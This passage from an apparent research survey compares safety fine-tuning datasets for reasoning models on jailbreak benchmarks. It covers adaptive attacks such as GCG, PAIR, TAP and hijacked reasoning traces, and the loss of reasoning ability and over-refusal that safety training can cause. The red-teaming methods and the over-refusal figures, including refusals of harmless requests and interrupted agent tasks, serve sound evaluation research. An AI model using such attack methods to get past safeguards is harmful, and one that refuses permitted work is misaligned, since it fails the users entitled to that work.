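The researchers argue that SInternal transfers better because it teaches models to understand safety. They had models judge whether the base model's answers to jailbreaks were safe, and scored the judgements with F1, which penalises both missed unsafe answers and false alarms. Training on STAR-1 lowered the score for all three models, including from 71.1 to 53.9 for the 14-billion-parameter model, while training with SInternal raised it to between 86 and 89. But SInternal trains models on exactly this task, so a high score is expected.

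Explicit checking doesn't fully explain the result either. Under attack, 50.4% of SInternal's traces contained a check of its own behaviour, but 78.8% of its responses were safe, so more than a third of the safe responses came without a visible check.

### What StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak predict

In the table above, STAR-1 cut attack success by 97% on StrongREJECT, but by only 80% on disguised versions of the same requests, 55% on WildJailbreak and 39% on Fortress. Average attack success on Trotter did not change. A large gain on StrongREJECT is therefore good evidence that a model will refuse similar requests, but weak evidence that it will resist unfamiliar disguises.

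WildJailbreak results predict performance on other disguised requests better than StrongREJECT results do. SafeChain, STAR-1 and SInternal had the same ranking on WildJailbreak, Fortress and Jailbreak-R1, whereas STAR-1 came first on StrongREJECT. But WildJailbreak did not predict the results on Trotter, where SafeChain did slightly better than STAR-1 on all three models.

A model that does better on WildJailbreak can do worse against adaptive attacks. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the STAR-1 model gave harmful responses to 12.8% of WildJailbreak requests, compared with 24.0% for the fine-tuned DeShortcut-Align model. But 16 of 100 GCG attacks succeeded against the STAR-1 model and only 5 against the DeShortcut-Align model. Under PAIR and TAP, the models differed by only two successful attacks per method, which could be chance.

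Neither benchmark can replace tests with scattered requests or hijacked reasoning. A developer who expects a model to read long documents from untrusted sources should test it on scattered requests, whatever its scores on the standard benchmarks.

### What a fair adaptive test requires

The attack has to start from scratch against every trained model, with the same number of attempts and the same information. Reusing prompts that worked on the base model tests only whether old attacks still work. Reporting success after each attempt would also show whether a defence stops attackers or only slows them down.

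A test should let the attacker see whatever a real attacker could. Liu and colleagues gave PAIR and TAP only the model's final answers, which fits a service that hides its reasoning traces, but someone attacking an open-weight model could also read the traces. Liu and colleagues also adapted GCG to make the model skip its reasoning and start complying, because searching through a full trace would take too much computation. A model that resists this attack could still fail once it starts to reason, so the test should also include attacks on the trace.

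Tests should put harmless requests through the same disguises, because otherwise a model that refuses anything written as a puzzle would look robust. Fu and colleagues did something similar when they split harmless requests into pieces, but they did it to check whether larger models could combine the pieces, not to measure over-refusal in STAR-1 or SafePath.

Judge errors also affect the measured gains. Liu and colleagues sampled 150 responses each from their trained model and the base model. Llama Guard agreed with human labels on 98.7% of the trained model's responses but only 77.3% of the base model's. Training raised the defence rate by 45.3 points according to Llama Guard's labels, but by 34.7 points according to the human labels.

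## What safety fine-tuning costs in reasoning ability

In March 2025, Huang and colleagues reported that safety fine-tuning had cut one reasoning model's average accuracy almost in half. Later studies found much smaller losses, and sometimes none. The size of the loss seems to depend mostly on the training settings, the text of the examples and the base model. Small losses are common, but the usual benchmarks can't reliably detect them.

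### The Safety Tax experiment

Huang and colleagues tested the claim that SafeChain makes models safer without weakening their reasoning. They used three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models built on Qwen: s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B and an R1-Distill model. They fine-tuned all the weights for five epochs on 1,000 examples from either DirectRefusal or SafeChain, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight GPUs.

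| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

After fine-tuning on DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B scored lower on all three tests than the chat model had before reasoning training. The other two models, which were tested only on GPQA, also lost everything they had gained from reasoning training. R1-Distill fell from 55.6% to 40.4%, the chat model's score, and LIMO fell from 49.5% to 34.9%. Fine-tuning on SafeChain lowered LIMO's accuracy by 8.1 points and slightly raised its rate of harmful answers, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

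The models may have mostly kept their ability to reason but use it less, since every DirectRefusal example teaches a one-sentence trace. This is a guess, because Huang and colleagues did not report trace lengths on the reasoning tests. But *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning can make reasoning models stop producing valid traces. It reports the share of responses with a valid trace separately from accuracy, and it would be useful for safety studies to do the same.

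Huang and colleagues concluded that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety when safety training follows reasoning training. They tested only supervised fine-tuning and noted that reinforcement learning might give different results. Some later work stated the claim more strongly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" cause.

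### Learning rates and large losses

Zhang, Loye and colleagues tested four learning rates on the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, using their improved, short and template traces.

| Learning rate | Attack success | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Much higher than at 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Slightly better |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Lowest or nearly lowest for all three kinds of trace | Close to the base model |
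| 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻⁴ | Higher | Much worse |

At learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁶, the model became both less safe and worse at reasoning. However, the best rate sometimes led to more over-refusal than any other rate, up to 12%.

The large losses in other studies came from training at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the best rate in this experiment. The table covers only studies that updated all the weights.

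| Study | Base model | Training data | Learning rate | Change in average reasoning accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | −30.9 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | −7.1 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | −39.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | R1-ACT | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | −36.7 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | STAR-1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | −17.1 |
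| Wang and colleagues | Five R1-Distill models | STAR-1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | −1.1 |
| Zhang, Loye and colleagues | Three R1-Distill models and Qwen3-14B | Five kinds of reasoning trace | Probably 5 × 10⁻⁶ | −5.3 to +2.1 |

The two STAR-1 results are the most informative pair because they used the same dataset, and reasoning scores fell about 15 times as much at the higher learning rate. But Xie and colleagues' limit on response length may also have affected their scores, and they used an s1.1 model. The s1.1 models learned to reason from only 1,000 examples, so a second set of 1,000 may overwrite that training more easily. That would fit the Safety Tax experiment, where training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of s1.1-32B much more than that of the R1-Distill model at the same learning rate.

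High rates don't always weaken safety either. After training on each of the three datasets, Xie and colleagues' model responded safely to more than 95% of WildJailbreak requests. The poor safety results at high rates in the 7-billion-parameter experiment may therefore be specific to that model, its training data or the attacks.

Some of these models also seem to have kept training long after they had learned to refuse. Xie and colleagues found that training on only 10 DirectRefusal examples raised the average share of safe responses from 38.3% to 89.3%, while training on 1,000 raised it to 99.5%. In another of their experiments, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the number of DirectRefusal examples grew from 100 to 600. They did not report the 10-example model's reasoning accuracy, so it isn't clear how much accuracy stopping early would have preserved. Stopping early would not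 have prevented over-refusal, since the 10-example and 1,000-example models both refused about half of the harmless XSTest requests.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) covers the reverse problem, how ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety. It argues that researchers should measure safety and capability together because studies differ so much in adapter rank, learning rate and number of epochs. One way to do this for safety datasets is to tune each recipe until the models reason equally well, then compare their harmful-response rates.

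### Is the cost inevitable?

Several models became safer without reasoning worse. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with ThinkSafe and cut its average harmful-response rate from 25.8% to 6.0%, while its reasoning accuracy went from 82.7% to 82.9%. Zhang, Loye and colleagues fine-tuned four models on each of five kinds of reasoning trace. Average accuracy rose in seven of the 20 results, stayed the same in one and fell in twelve, but only five of the losses were larger than 2 points.

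The largest of those losses, 5.3 points, was on the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. That measurement is questionable because the model scored only 63.8% on MATH-500 before any safety training, compared with 87.4% in Lee and colleagues' tests. The set-up may have kept it from getting credit for correct answers.

Even the ranking of datasets by how much they harm reasoning can change between experiments. In the Safety Tax experiment, DirectRefusal harmed reasoning far more than SafeChain. But when Lee and colleagues trained adapters on Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, SafeChain lowered reasoning scores by 3.5 and 2.9 points, and DirectRefusal by only 0.8 and 0.3. SafeChain's much longer training is a likely reason.

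There is also a mathematical argument against inevitability. *SAVeR²* uses reinforcement learning on safety prompts and reasoning problems together. At each step, let g_s be the gradient of the safety loss, g_r the gradient of the reasoning loss and η the learning rate. For small steps, the safety part of the update lowers reasoning performance by about

−η⟨g_s, g_r⟩,

where ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is the inner product, which is negative when the two gradients conflict. If they don't conflict, the safety update costs nothing to first order. If they do, the method replaces g_s with

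g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r,

which removes only the conflicting part. For example, if g_r is (0, 1) and g_s is (3, −1), the corrected safety gradient is (3, 0), and most of the safety update survives. The paper reports better safety without a loss of general reasoning on models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters.

This protection is approximate. The formula's error grows with the square of the learning rate, so large steps can still damage reasoning, and the correction protects only the kinds of reasoning in the training mix. Low-rank adapters and traces rewritten in the model's own style can also reduce the loss of reasoning ability.

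The evidence therefore contradicts the claim that safety training always reduces reasoning ability. But it doesn't rule out a typical loss of about a point, which most of these studies would have missed.

### What the benchmarks can detect

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so in a simple average with MATH-500, one AIME problem counts as much as about 17 MATH-500 problems. Safety Tax reports that s1.1-32B lost 7.1 points on average after fine-tuning on SafeChain. Almost half of that loss came from AIME, where the model solved 9 problems instead of 12. This drop could be due to chance, since McNemar's test gives p = 0.25 even if the model failed three problems it had solved before and solved no new ones. The loss on MATH-500 is better evidence, because the model got 21 more of the 500 problems wrong (p = 0.03 in an unpaired test). The losses from DirectRefusal are far too large to be due to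 chance.

Repeating each problem helps. If pᵢ is the model's chance of solving problem i, the random error in the difference between two models has a standard deviation of

√(2 × mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / 30K),

where K is the number of attempts per problem. Suppose the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.1, which is plausible if the models nearly always solve some problems and nearly always fail others. With one attempt, a change would have to exceed about 16 points to stand out from the noise. With the four attempts that Zhang, Loye and colleagues used, the threshold is 8 points, and with Lee and colleagues' eight it is about 6.

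The way researchers define the tax can also make it look larger. *SAVeR²* defines it as

tax = max(0, accuracy before − accuracy after),

so a gain counts as zero. If training had no real effect, random losses would count and random gains would not. The average tax would then be about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the noise, or 3.3 points for AIME with one attempt per problem. Reporting gains as well as losses avoids this bias.

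### The Pareto frontier

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model dominates. Choosing a model off the frontier makes no sense, because another model dominates it.

The table applies this to Lee and colleagues' results for the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. Harm is the average rate of harmful responses on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak.

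| Training | Harm | Over-refusal | Reasoning accuracy | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.0% | 0.4% | 67.7% | Yes |
| SafePath | 49.7% | 0.4% | 66.4% | Yes |
| SafeChain | 44.4% | 1.6% | 64.1% | No, ThinkSafe dominates it |
| SafeKey | 25.1% | 8.0% | 62.9% | No, ThinkSafe dominates it |
| ThinkSafe | 24.9% | 1.6% | 67.6% | Yes |
| DirectRefusal | 21.9% | 50.0% | 62.9% | No, STAR-1 dominates it |
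| STAR-1 | 14.1% | 12.0% | 64.5% | Yes |

A model on the frontier can still be a poor choice. The base model is on it only because it refused three fewer harmless requests than ThinkSafe and scored 0.1 points higher on reasoning, although it gave more than twice as many harmful responses. Few developers would choose the base model or SafePath, which leaves STAR-1 and ThinkSafe as the realistic options.

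### Choosing between STAR-1 and ThinkSafe

Compared with ThinkSafe, STAR-1 has 10.8 points less harm, 10.4 points more over-refusal and 3.1 points less reasoning accuracy. A developer could combine these in a weighted sum, with weights w_h for harm, w_o for over-refusal and w_r for lost reasoning. The two models tie when

10.8 w_h = 10.4 w_o + 3.1 w_r.

ThinkSafe ranks above STAR-1 when harm, over-refusal and reasoning all count equally. If only over-refusal and reasoning have equal weight, STAR-1 ranks higher once harm has more than about 38% of the total weight. If over-refusal has no weight, that threshold falls to 22%.

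Sensible weights depend on how often each kind of request arrives and how bad each mistake is. Suppose, for illustration, that two services each receive 10,000 requests and the benchmark differences carry over to their users.

| Out of 10,000 requests | Public chatbot | Mathematics tool |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 5 |
| Harmless requests that look sensitive | 200 | 10 |
| Hard reasoning problems | 500 | 9,000 |
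| Harmful responses STAR-1 would avoid | 10.8 | 0.5 |
| Extra wrongly refused requests | 20.8 | 1.0 |
| Extra wrong answers | 15.3 | 275 |

If a wrong refusal is as bad as a wrong answer, the chatbot's developer should prefer STAR-1 when a harmful response is at least 3.3 times as bad as either. The mathematics tool's developer should prefer it only when a harmful response is at least about 500 times as bad.

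The second figure depends heavily on the kind of mathematics. About two-thirds of ThinkSafe's reasoning lead over STAR-1 comes from AIME, where it scored 8.3 points higher. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, it led by only 0.3 points. For a tool that handles mostly school problems, the figure would fall from about 500 to about 50. ThinkSafe's average lead also shrank from 3.1 to 1.7 points when Lee and colleagues filtered its training data with WildGuard instead of Llama-Guard-3.

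### When a minimum safety level is better

Ranking models by a weighted sum of safety and reasoning scores lets enough correct mathematics answers make up for a dangerous response. That may be acceptable when the worst likely response is mildly offensive, but it is a poor rule for a service where one response could contribute to serious injury. The developer of such a service could first set a maximum harmful-response rate, then choose the most capable and least over-cautious model that meets it.

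With a limit of 30% average harm, ThinkSafe would be the best choice in the table above. With a limit of 20%, only STAR-1 would qualify, and with a limit of 10%, none would. A weighted sum would still rank one of them first, whereas the 10% limit shows the developer that none of these models is safe enough to release without other protection.

The limit should apply to each type of request as well as to the average. STAR-1's average of 14.1% includes 3.5% on StrongREJECT and 21.3% on HarmBench, so it would fail a 20% limit applied to each benchmark separately. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) notes that a fine-tuned model can stay within a limit on average safety loss and still get worse on a sizeable share of prompts. If the limit on the average increase in loss is 0.1, for example, the loss could rise by 1.0 on one prompt in ten and stay the same on the rest.

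### Costs outside the benchmarks

These studies measure reasoning with mathematics, science and short programming problems. Lee and colleagues leave conversations with several turns and agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, to future work. A loss too small to see on AIME could matter a lot in those settings. If any mistake ruins a 50-step task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61% of tasks, and one that does so 98% of the time finishes 36%. Real agents can often correct their mistakes, so the actual difference would probably be smaller.

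Over-refusal could also add up over the steps of an agent's task. Agents often do things that look risky out of context, such as deleting files or reading passwords from a configuration file. A 0.5% chance of wrongly refusing at each step would interrupt 22% of 50-step tasks. XSTest can't measure this because each of its prompts is a single request, with no earlier work to lose.
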